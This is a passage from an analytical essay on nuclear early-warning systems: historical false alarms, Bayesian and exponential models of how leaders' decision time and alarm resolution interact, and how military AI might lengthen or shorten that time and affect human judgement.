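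Short decision time also limits the president's options. Knight-Boyle explains that an officer always near the president carries a book of prepared attack options. Planners can devise a small new strike fairly quickly, but lawyers and staff must still review it, and a large strike with new objectives would take longer than the crisis allows. The president may also wait for the attack to land, but some people who might recommend waiting could be unreachable, because the emergency conference begins with whichever advisers answer.

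An attack could be faster still if a submarine fired a missile on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path than usual. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, found that such flights could be about as short as the time needed to launch land-based missiles in reply. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to use such trajectories and might instead move a few submarines closer to their targets. Blair thought that cruise missiles from stealthy submarines would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, leaving no decision time.

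### The deadline comes from posture as well as physics

The half-hour deadline applies only to the land-based missiles. In Blair's own schedule, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the launch.

Whether a state can afford to wait is partly a matter of arithmetic. If it has N warheads, a share s of them would survive a first strike, and it needs R of them to deter an attack, then it can ride out the attack when

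N × s ≥ R.

One hypothetical state has 1,000 warheads, of which 40 per cent would survive an attack, and needs 100 to retaliate. It would have 400 left, four times what it needs, and could wait even if only 10 per cent survived, so it has a short deadline only if it chooses one. Another hypothetical state has 60 warheads, of which 10 per cent would survive, and needs 20. It would have only six left, so it must fire on warning or accept that its threat may fail, unless it can make more of its weapons hard to find.

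The second state may not be able to launch on warning either, because that requires sensors it can trust. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that Soviet officials at first did not think launch on warning was possible because their early-warning systems were too poor. The Soviets later improved these systems, and Vladimir Putin's remarks in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia now plans to strike back on warning.

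Surviving warheads are also useless if nobody can order their use. Suppose that 400 of the first state's warheads survive but orders reach only a quarter of them. It then has 100 usable warheads, exactly the number it needs. The Congressional Research Service treats damage to the command system as a more important reason for haste than the loss of weapons. The survival rate can also change. The Atlantic Council raises the possibility of Russia and China attacking American forces together or one after the other, which could leave fewer weapons than an attack by either country alone.

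The United States has many more weapons than the second state, but it has kept an option to launch on warning since the late 1970s. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive show officials arguing about it throughout. Robert McNamara, by one account, said that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Harold Brown, who later held the same post, thought the option would make an attack on the missile fields riskier and less attractive. William Odom, a White House official, wanted to cancel it in 1979. He thought the warning systems were not good enough and pointed out that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". The Reagan administration decided not to rely on launching on warning, but to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States might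 do it.

Brown's and Reagan's arguments concern what the enemy believes, and a large surviving force doesn't answer them completely. An attacker might find it worthwhile to destroy 600 warheads even if 400 remained. But the forces and procedures that make an attacker uncertain also make it possible to launch by mistake. The Congressional Research Service records both positions in the current dispute. Critics say that without a prompt option, a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders say that the president can already wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

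A state that plans to launch on warning can require both satellites and radar to report an attack before it fires, or it can act on a report from either one. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call the stricter rule "launch under attack" and only the looser one "launch on warning", although the US Joint Chiefs of Staff once defined the two terms identically. The looser rule adds about five minutes of decision time for a land-based attack and about three for an attack from the sea, according to the estimates they use for the United States. They assume that the United States and Russia would both apply the stricter rule in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. If so, leaders in a crisis would gain time by accepting weaker evidence.

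### What ended five false alarms

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. Marsh compares these to the two kinds of error in a statistical test, since reducing one increases the other unless the equipment changes. Because missing an attack could be disastrous, militaries set their sensors to be very sensitive. Better sensors can reduce both errors. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, says confidence in a warning can be very high, though there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

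Five incidents show how people have found out that a warning was false.

In October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a mass of missiles coming from the Soviet Union. The radar had picked up its own signal reflected from the rising moon. Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

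In November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet attack because a war-game simulation had got into the live system. In June 1980 a defective computer chip produced reports of another, and according to Common Dreams (2016), the Pentagon woke President Carter's national security adviser. Both times, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack. In 1980 the number of missiles on the displays also kept changing in ways that made no sense.

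In September 1983, sunlight caused a Soviet satellite to falsely report five American missiles. As the previous section described, Stanislav Petrov thought five were too few for a real attack.

In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. The alarm ended when tracking showed the rocket was heading away from Russia.

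The third claim fits some of these cases better than others. In 1979, 1980 and 1995, people needed minutes to phone a radar station or follow a flight path, and a shorter deadline would have left them with less evidence. In 1960 and 1983, they relied more on reasoning about what the enemy would plausibly do, which takes less time but requires someone who knows what a real attack should look like.

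People also found the mistake in all five cases. The false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows how slow a correction can be. An employee of the state's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Knight-Boyle reports that the agency took 18 minutes to correct it by email and 38 by text message. The text message arrived later than a real missile from Russia would have. The military had detected no missile, so there was no comparable danger of a launch.

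### How near they came to war

An alarm can be graded by how far up the chain of command it travelled. Marsh describes three levels in the American system. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to look into a possible launch. If the ground stations confirm what the officers see, senior officers join a threat assessment conference. If NORAD then reports high confidence in the threat, the president joins a missile attack conference.

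Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences and no more than two threat assessment conferences, according to an appendix by Barrett and colleagues. No missile attack conference is known to have taken place. Barrett and colleagues treat the 1983 Soviet alarm that Petrov handled as roughly equal to a threat assessment conference, and the Norwegian rocket alarm as roughly equal to a missile attack conference. By that measure the rocket alarm was more serious, although Petrov's story is much better known.

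But 1995 was a calm year in relations between Russia and the United States, while 1983 was one of the tensest of the Cold War. The 1983 alarm did not travel as far up the chain of command, but it may have been more dangerous if the people above Petrov were readier to believe it. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, and experts disagree about how close many of them came to causing one.

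People who find the record reassuring can point out that a safeguard worked in every alarm. Marsh stresses that trained staff check the data at each step, and that a separate computer system controls the missiles. The Congressional Research Service reports the view that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues instead that the option to launch quickly makes a mistaken attack significantly more likely and brings no appreciable security.

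The safe outcome of all five alarms does not show how close they came to nuclear war. If each had carried a one-in-eight chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would have been (7/8)⁵, or about 51 per cent, so a safe outcome is unsurprising even if the danger was large. Judging how close an alarm came to war requires estimating what people further up the chain of command would have done, and most of them never had to decide.

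### What a warning should make a leader believe

Petrov's reasoning and NORAD's doubts about the moon can both be put in terms of Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief. Let p be the probability of an attack before the warning, and f the probability that a sensor reports an attack when there isn't one. If the sensor never misses a real attack, the probability of an attack after a warning is

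p / (p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose that f is 0.1 per cent and that the chance of an attack in a given peacetime period is one in a million. These figures are illustrative. Over a million such periods, one would expect about 1,000 false warnings and one real one, so the probability that a particular warning is real is only about 0.1 per cent, even though the sensor is rarely wrong.

Now suppose the two countries are close to war, and the chance of an attack in the same period is 1 per cent. Over 100,000 periods there would be 1,000 real warnings and 99 false ones, so a warning would be real about 91 per cent of the time. The sensor's report is identical in the two cases, but the chance that it is real depends on the political context.

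A second sensor of a different kind helps, as long as the two don't fail for the same reason. If each gives a false warning in 0.1 per cent of periods, both will do so in one period in a million. Warnings from both in peacetime would then raise the probability of an attack to about 50 per cent. The war-game simulation of 1979 shows that an error in the computers that collect the data can make several sensors appear to agree.

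NORAD once had a rule for combining technical and political evidence. According to Blair, quoted in the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, it gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence. A tense political situation and one false alarm could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. On the figures above, a second sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. Intelligence reports would deserve the same weight only if they had raised the odds from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and even then a single warning would make an attack only about 50 per cent likely. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

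Petrov also considered the size of the attack. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms of that size remained as common as before. In the tense case, the probability of an attack would fall from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. Intelligence about how an enemy would fight can be as useful as another sensor, although it will be misleading if the enemy has changed its plans.

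The weak point in this calculation is p, the probability that a rival attacks in a certain kind of crisis. Nobody can observe it, so leaders have to estimate it from speeches, troop movements and their beliefs about the other side. A leader who puts p at 1 per cent will judge a warning 91 per cent likely to be real, while one who puts it at 0.01 per cent will judge the same warning 9 per cent likely to be real.

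Even a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real isn't enough to decide what to do, because the leader also has to consider what would be lost by waiting. If the leader waited and the attack were real, the state with 1,000 warheads would still have 400. Firing at once would keep more of them from being destroyed, but at a 9 per cent risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### How often an alarm would outlast the deadline

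Leaders don't have to act on the first report if they can wait for better evidence. The danger is that the deadline arrives first. Suppose that serious false alarms occur r times a year, that staff take m minutes on average to resolve one, and that leaders have T minutes. The expected number of alarms still unresolved at the deadline each year is

r × exp(−T/m).

Suppose there is one serious alarm a year, and resolving it takes two minutes on average. If leaders have ten minutes to decide, an alarm will go unresolved about once every 148 years. If they have six minutes, it will happen about once every 20 years. The table also includes a slower average of 3.5 minutes and a deadline of three minutes, which is close to the best case for an attack from the sea. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

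| Decision time | Average of 2 minutes to resolve | Average of 3.5 minutes to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One in 148 years | One in 17 years |
| 6 minutes | One in 20 years | One in 5.6 years |
| 3 minutes | One in 4.5 years | One in 2.4 years |

Doubling the time available has the same effect as halving the time needed, because the ratio of T to m is what matters. AI could alter T, m or r.

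The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, that T is measured from the start of the alarm, and that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. This last assumption means that staff who have worked on an alarm for five minutes are no closer to an answer than when they began.

The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful in a crisis, when one alarm can lead to another. NICAP's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* describes how this might happen. One side raises the readiness of its forces while it checks a warning, the other sees this and responds, and the response seems to confirm the original alarm.

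The exponential distribution probably makes long alarms look too rare. Suppose that 95 per cent of alarms take an average of two minutes to resolve and the other 5 per cent take an average of 20. With ten minutes available, an unresolved alarm would occur about once in 27 years, compared with once in 148 years under the simple formula. Extra minutes help much less with the slower alarms, which may need a different kind of evidence.

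An unresolved alarm would also not necessarily lead to a launch, because leaders might still decide to wait. How often they would wait is the hardest quantity to estimate.

The published models differ mainly in how they treat the decision to retaliate and what they count as an alarm. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data, assumed a policy of launch on warning, and concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50 per cent of lengthy crises. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for assuming that retaliation follows automatically if the deadline passes, and for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm. Many of those conferences dealt with missile tests, natural phenomena and changes to the sensors.

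Marsh's objection greatly affects the result. NORAD's median yearly figure is 149 display conferences, or about 12 in a 30-day crisis. Barrett and colleagues take 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time to resolve one. Their most likely figure for the time leaders have in a land-based attack on the United States is about 20 minutes under the looser sensor rule. If every alarm resembled such an attack and leaders had that long, the formula gives about 0.04 unresolved alarms in the crisis. If every alarm resembled an attack from the sea and leaders had 3.25 minutes, it gives nearly five. Under a model that assumes automatic launch, war would be unlikely in the first case and almost certain in the second.

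Barrett and colleagues use the same exponential formula for display conferences during a crisis, but they add a chance that leaders will decide not to launch. Their method resembles risk assessments for nuclear power plants. They trace each chain of events that could lead to a mistaken launch, assign a range of values to each link, and run the calculation 10,000 times. The median result is a 0.9 per cent chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning, and the mean is about 2 per cent. The 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent.

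Much of that range reflects uncertainty about how leaders would respond to an alarm. No known alarm has reached an American or Russian leader as a seemingly confirmed attack during a crisis between the two countries. The model therefore treats every probability of launching in that situation, from zero to one, as equally likely, so the average is one half. For calm periods there is one case, the Norwegian rocket, and the average is one third. A reader who thinks a president would almost never fire on a warning should expect a much lower risk than the model gives.

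The model covers warning systems in use since about 1975, and there was no mistaken launch in the 37 years to 2012. That record rules out little of the model's range of risk estimates. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of going 37 years without a mistaken launch would be about 47 per cent. At 7 per cent a year, it would be about 7 per cent, so the top of the range looks too high.

When Barrett and colleagues assume that leaders get as much warning of an attack from the sea as of one from land, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Their formula assumes that longer deadlines always help, so this result is an estimate of how large the benefit might be if the third claim is right, and is not evidence for the claim itself. The better evidence is still the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995, which ended when people checked a sensor or watched where a rocket was going.

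## Judging whether AI shortens or lengthens decision time

The first half of the argument's fourth claim is that AI shortens decision time, but some uses of AI should lengthen it. By the previous section's formula, the number of alarms still unresolved at the deadline each year is r × exp(−T/m), where r is the number of serious alarms a year, T is the minutes leaders have, and m is the average minutes staff need to resolve an alarm. Software that sorts warnings reduces this number by lowering m. Other uses of AI, including some with no direct connection to nuclear weapons, could increase it by lowering T or raising r.

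### Sorting warnings faster

US Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). The Space Force therefore funded software that screens out false tracks before operators see them. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the method could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate, operators would see about 240 false alarms for each real event.

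Most of these are routine detections that never leave the warning centre. Removing them would not have prevented the alarm of 1979, when a war-game simulation got into the live system, but it would free staff to examine the tracks that matter. The trial is also weak evidence that the software would never discard a real missile. If real events were as rare in the trial as in daily work, the trial contained only about 80 of them. A filter that wrongly discarded 2 per cent of real events would still have a one-in-five chance of keeping all 80.

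Some of the time saved could go to the president. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that recognising a launch sooner could recover some of the time lost to faster missiles and let leaders reason more deliberately. In Blair's schedule for a land-based attack, the first assessment takes about three minutes. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) is a Pentagon request for software that would combine data on space and missile threats and produce results within five seconds of the data arriving, ideally within two. If software could do the whole first assessment that quickly, the president would have about ten minutes instead of seven, but the extra three would come before radar could confirm the attack.

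Marsh's timeline for an attack from the sea allows only half a minute for the first assessment and another half-minute to assess the radar report. Even perfect software would save at most a minute on these assessments, so AI would help least in the kind of attack that leaves leaders the least time. It can't slow the missile or bring it over the radar's horizon sooner, and staff would still need time to locate the president.

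Better detection can also create more work. Matt McHugh of SciTec, which writes software for American missile-warning satellites, says AI is helping to make the missile-warning system dramatically more sensitive (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, which is why his company wants machine learning to sort them. The extra false tracks will therefore offset some of the benefit of AI sorting.

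The lack of data from a large nuclear attack is a harder problem. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, which makes errors more likely. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. That could show that an object is a missile, but not why anyone would start a war with only five, which was Petrov's question in 1983.

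### Faster conventional war

AI is also speeding up conventional war, and leaders who are losing one quickly may have to think about nuclear weapons sooner than they expected. Horowitz describes the fear that they will lose before they have time to make a reasoned decision. They might respond by adopting launch on warning or allowing lower-ranking officers to order a launch. They would then have less time to decide in every later alarm, including false ones.

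In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior US arms control official, describes another route to the same danger. Ford argues that leaders at war with a nuclear power have to try to win the conventional war while keeping it from becoming a nuclear one. A command centre may be an excellent conventional target but a terrible one to strike if the enemy also uses it to control nuclear missiles. Software designed to win the conventional war might propose destroying it, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. A commander with a week to choose targets has a good chance of noticing the problem, but may miss it if the plan changes every few minutes.

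There is good evidence that AI speeds up the choice of targets. Ford cites reports that an operator using Project Maven, an American targeting system, can approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, June 2026) describes a two-week exercise in Las Vegas in which the two services tested AI tools meant to speed up decisions across air, space, sea, land and cyber operations. Singer reports in the commentary for AI Frontiers that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, using AI to track and select them.

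But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show whether this pace would push a nuclear power towards an early decision. Choosing targets was also probably not the main limit on the four-week campaign, since one Maven operator signing off 80 targets an hour could get through 10,000 in about five days of round-the-clock work. Ford mentions that the range of weapons, the time they take to arrive and the number in stock also limit the pace.

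Horowitz gives the strongest reply to the fear of sudden defeat. He argues that countries already plan for nuclear decisions in wars that are going badly, and that those plans allow for stress and short deadlines. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, the case that worries Ford.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also shorten a state's decision time by making its submarines and mobile missiles easier for an adversary to find, because the state can safely wait only if enough of them would survive a first strike. This could happen even if the state used no AI in its own warning system.

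On land, software could combine images and signals from drones and satellites quickly enough to follow missile launchers as they move. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines going out on patrol. Horowitz cites Task Force Ocean, a US Navy programme that sought to build large sets of ocean data and train software to track better than people can.

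A mobile launcher can escape even after it has been located. If it can travel at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrives. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that a conventional weapon already circling nearby could get round this by striking soon after receiving the order. With a three-minute delay, the launcher could move only two kilometres. The United States used drones in this way against hidden Iranian missiles in 2026, but according to AI Frontiers, Iran kept trying to fire before the drones arrived.

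An attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the launchers at about the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Those odds would deter most attackers, but the defender would expect to have only two or three launchers left and might decide that waiting was too dangerous. A state can therefore lose decision time well before a disarming strike against it becomes worth the risk. Sethi similarly warns in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that inflated beliefs about the advantages of AI could push states into riskier postures to avoid being neutralised.

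Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Horowitz explains that underwater drones would have to be quiet enough to escape detection and stay at sea for long periods, but their small size limits the power they can carry. They also struggle to communicate under water. Even watching the British and Chinese submarines that must pass through known narrow passages would take so many sensors that batteries and AI would have to improve and electronics would have to get smaller.

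Vaddi and Chris McGuire disagreed about this on ChinaTalk. McGuire thinks AI will need much less signal to pick a submarine out of the noise, and that governments can't count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to transparent, and expects navies to use AI to hide submarines as well as to find them. But he thinks even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire has not shown how the sensors would overcome the limits Horowitz describes. Still, navies buy submarines to last 30 to 50 years, and it would be rash to assume those limits will hold that long.

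### Expecting the other side to act at machine speed

A's leaders may also hurry if they believe that B has software ready to order an attack within seconds. They may shorten their own procedures, give launch authority to more officers or automate some of the steps, even if B has automated nothing. Horowitz notes that outsiders can't directly observe how much autonomy a system has, so reassurance from B may not help much.

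Most of the evidence that AI shortens decision time is warnings from officials and analysts. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told a conference in August 2026 that AI may let adversaries speed up targeting and so shorten decision time, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. Singer says many people believe AI will favour whoever strikes first. He compares this with the belief before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. The earlier belief was wrong, but it helped to hurry governments into war.

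A may not lose by deciding more slowly than B, mainly because a faster decision by B doesn't shorten its missiles' flight time. Being slower would hurt A only if A gained something by firing first, and it gains little if its submarines can survive an attack and fire later. The fear of being slower is most dangerous when A already doubts that its forces would survive.

Some new weapons may reduce the time between detection and impact. Singer argues that boost-glide weapons, which separate from a rocket and then manoeuvre towards their target, use AI to steer around sensors and defences. He says they could cut the time for verifying and answering an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Part of that difference reflects what he includes in the total, since Blair's stricter count gives the president only seven minutes even against ordinary missiles. Satellites can also detect the rockets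 at launch, so leaders would mainly lose time after radar confirms the attack. That loss matters most to a state that insists on evidence from both satellites and radar.

Less time may also lead to poorer decisions. Singer points out that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban crisis and later rejected them.

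### Fabricated information

AI makes convincing false information easier to produce, which can prolong a crisis unhelpfully. Staff need time to check whether a video of a president announcing an attack is real, and that may leave them fewer minutes to assess a missile warning. In the formula, fakes could raise both the number of alarms and the time needed to resolve each one.

They could also make a separate false alarm more believable, because a leader who already expects an attack will trust the same sensor warning more. A fake mobilisation order could create that expectation without touching the warning system. An enemy might also interfere with the system itself. Horowitz mentions corrupted training data and false signals meant to deceive the software.

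According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. So fakes can reach the leaders of nuclear states, though none of these caused a nuclear alarm.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that he doubts whether the problem is very different in nuclear matters, and said that AI can also help to identify fakes. His example was Grok, a chatbot that he said catches a large share of the clearly false posts on Twitter. This is only mildly reassuring, since a forger working for a government would take more care than the people who write most of those posts. A better reason for doubt is that a fake video does not appear on radar, so warning staff can check it against their sensors, as they did with the false displays of 1979 and 1980. The danger is greatest when a fake coincides with a sensor fault, or when an enemy arranges both.

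### Putting numbers on the trade

The unresolved-alarm formula can take account of mistakes by the software. Let e be the share of false alarms that the machine wrongly confirms and people then accept as real. The expected number of alarms a year that are either unresolved at the deadline or wrongly accepted is

r × [e + (1 − e) × exp(−T/m)].

The previous section's example assumed one serious false alarm a year, six minutes to decide and an average of two minutes to resolve the alarm. On those assumptions, an alarm went unresolved about once in 20 years. If AI halves the average to one minute and makes no mistakes, the interval grows to about 400 years. If people also accept a wrong confirmation in 1 per cent of alarms, the interval falls to about 80 years. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

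| Case | Minutes available | Minutes to resolve, on average | Alarms a year | Wrongly confirmed and accepted | Unresolved or wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 1 | None | One in 20 years |
| Faster sorting | 6 | 1 | 1 | None | One in 400 years |
| Faster sorting with some errors | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1% | One in 80 years |
| The same errors and twice as many alarms | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1% | One in 40 years |
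| The same errors and half the time | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1% | One in 17 years |
| Faster sorting with more errors | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5% | One in 19 years |

If 1 per cent of alarms are wrongly accepted, AI still leaves this state four times better off than before. The benefit disappears when that share reaches about 4.7 per cent, or one alarm in 21. It also disappears if a rival's AI halves the time available, which could happen even if the state's own software worked perfectly.

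Extra time helps less once the machine makes mistakes. At an error rate of 1 per cent, even unlimited time would not reduce the total below one in 100 years, because people stop checking an alarm once they accept it as real. A wrongly accepted alarm is probably also more dangerous than an unresolved one, because leaders who think an alarm has been confirmed have less reason to wait than leaders who know they are uncertain.

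The calculation somewhat overstates the harm done by the software, since people sometimes accept false alarms without it. The value of e should therefore be only the increase that the software causes. That increase depends on how often people defer to a mistaken machine, which experimenters have studied in other kinds of work. Anyone considering a new warning system should ask for an estimate of the increase along with the promised improvement in speed.

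### Which states can afford to wait

Horowitz argues that these effects will depend mainly on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it could retaliate after an attack has little reason to accept unreliable software in return for speed, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders at the start of a war may take the risk. He presents this as a theory because there is hardly any evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability.

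He also expects the danger to change as people get used to a technology. They tend to trust it too much at first. After some failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. If distrust led staff to recheck every sound assessment by hand, they would use up the minutes the software had saved.

The theory predicts that the United States will be cautious, and so far it has been. Horowitz finds that senior American officials are far from enthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions. In 2016, when Russian sources were speculating about uncrewed nuclear bombers, the general in charge of American bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21. But the United States has also kept its option to launch on warning, despite having a large force that could survive an attack. A state that is confident its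 forces would survive may be less inclined to automate its decisions, yet still keep the option that gives its leaders the least time to decide.

Russia also has a very large arsenal, so the theory fits it less easily. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional war and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, which could explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. These include Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, though analysts disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. On ChinaTalk, McGuire said instead that Russia automates because its leaders do not trust their own people to carry out a launch order. Horowitz also thinks that autocrats may prefer algorithms to soldiers who might disobey. If distrust is the main reason,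 making Russia's weapons safer from attack would do little to reduce its interest in automation.

Horowitz expects Pakistan and North Korea to be most tempted to automate warning or retaliation, because they may see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable. He calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. Automation could save their leaders time, and they have fewer weapons in reserve if they decide to wait and check. They might accept an error rate that the United States would reject.

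AI might instead help a small nuclear power to wait. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed aircraft or vessels able to stay out for months could survive an attack better than crewed ones that often return to base. Their owner would be under less pressure to fire on warning, but nobody would be aboard to notice if something went wrong.

The theory also explains how one state's AI can affect another's decisions. American leaders may gain time if the United States uses AI to improve its warning, but North Korean leaders lose time if it uses AI to find their launchers, and they may hand more of their decisions to machines. A mistaken North Korean launch would then become more likely, which would also endanger the United States. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that American strategy already contains this conflict, because the United States wants its rivals to have secure forces in peacetime but would want to be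 able to find and destroy those forces in a nuclear war.

### Two sceptics

Singer thinks worrying about AI launching nuclear weapons distracts people from the ways it might lead humans to launch them. He argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and that neither presidents nor dictators would give up the most important decision they could face. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a nuclear launch, so he would have to approve the loss of his own power. Singer also thinks militaries have little practical need for AI in this role, because they need it to find thousands of moving targets, and planners have usually chosen nuclear targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 requests from the Chinese military for AI-related projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

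The Chinese evidence is useful but limited, because a government is unlikely to publish a request for its most secret nuclear software. Perimeter, described earlier, is also a possible counterexample to the claim that leaders would never give up control, although a human may have held the final authority to launch. Singer's argument is convincing about the choice to start a nuclear war in ordinary circumstances, but it does not rule out AI shortening the time in which a leader makes that choice. Singer himself says AI will shorten that time when he discusses machine speed.

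Ford's objection is that people compare AI support with an ideal that no president will have. He compares it with today's hurried choice from a short list of prepared attacks. Software might show what would happen if the president spared certain targets, and estimate how many civilians would die under each option. Its advice might be worse than that of experienced staff with several days to think, but Ford doubts that a president facing a nuclear warning would have either the staff or the time. He therefore thinks well-designed AI could allow more human judgement than the present system does.

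This comparison is right if the president must decide within minutes. But the United States could also wait and retaliate from its submarines, which might give the president hours to consult human advisers. Software that made a quick attack easier to plan could draw attention away from waiting, unless its designers included it among the choices. Ford is also more worried about AI in conventional war than about AI in nuclear command.

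### What militaries had adopted by late 2026

According to Scharre and Depp (2026), in June 2026 the Pentagon was prioritizing the use of AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work over nuclear uses. It had recently used AI in operations against Iran, mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning.

Within the American nuclear system, AI is most clearly established in missile warning. Space Operations Command announced that in September 2025 a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing data from warning satellites. Space Systems Command says the software detects threats faster and tracks them for longer, but does not mention AI in its announcement. McHugh, whose company sells the software, says AI runs throughout it. The Space Force planned to begin using its separate tool for reducing false tracks by early 2025, but it is not publicly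 clear whether it did.

The Defense Innovation Unit's project was at an earlier stage, with bids due on 24 September 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that are close together. The unit wants each alert to include a confidence score and the source of its data, which would help people check the alert. It also wants the software to work with analysts examining the alerts, with people only supervising, or automatically. The request does not mention nuclear decisions, but a tool that begins by helping analysts could later pass its results directly to other machines.

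Adoption in the rest of American NC3 seems to have been slower. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that engineers are only now replacing many of its analogue components with digital ones. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions but remain under human authority. Cotton also spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work had yet to happen.

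Less is known about Russia and China. Outsiders can't confirm reports that Russia's Perimeter system now uses AI. In November 2024, China agreed with the United States that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this leaves China free to use AI in warning systems or to track American submarines.

By late 2026, the best-documented military uses of AI were in conventional war, where it may shorten the time leaders have to make nuclear decisions. Its use in missile warning, where it could give them a few more minutes, was more limited and harder to confirm.

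## Testing whether people still exercise judgement when a machine advises them

The second half of the argument's fourth claim is that AI leads people to exercise less judgement in whatever time they have. Even if a government keeps its promise that a person will always make the decision, that person might approve everything the software recommends.

A test can measure whether the person adds anything by comparing how often they accept good advice with how often they accept bad advice. An officer who accepts all advice adds nothing, and neither does one who accepts half of the good and half of the bad, since tossing a coin would do as well. An officer who accepts 95 per cent of the good advice and 10 per cent of the bad adds a great deal.

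This affects the previous section's calculation, in which e was the share of false alarms that software wrongly confirms and people then accept. If w is the share that the software wrongly confirms, and a is the share of those mistakes that people accept, then

e = w × a.

Whether the software makes a state safer or less safe depends on how often staff accept its mistakes. Suppose that w is 10 per cent and that, as before, the state has six minutes to decide and one serious false alarm a year. If staff accept one in ten of the software's mistakes, e is 1 per cent. An alarm would go unresolved or be wrongly accepted about once in 80 years, compared with once in 20 years without the software. If staff accept half, e is 5 per cent and the benefit is gone. If they accept all of them, the interval falls to about ten years.

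### Two ways to trust a machine too much

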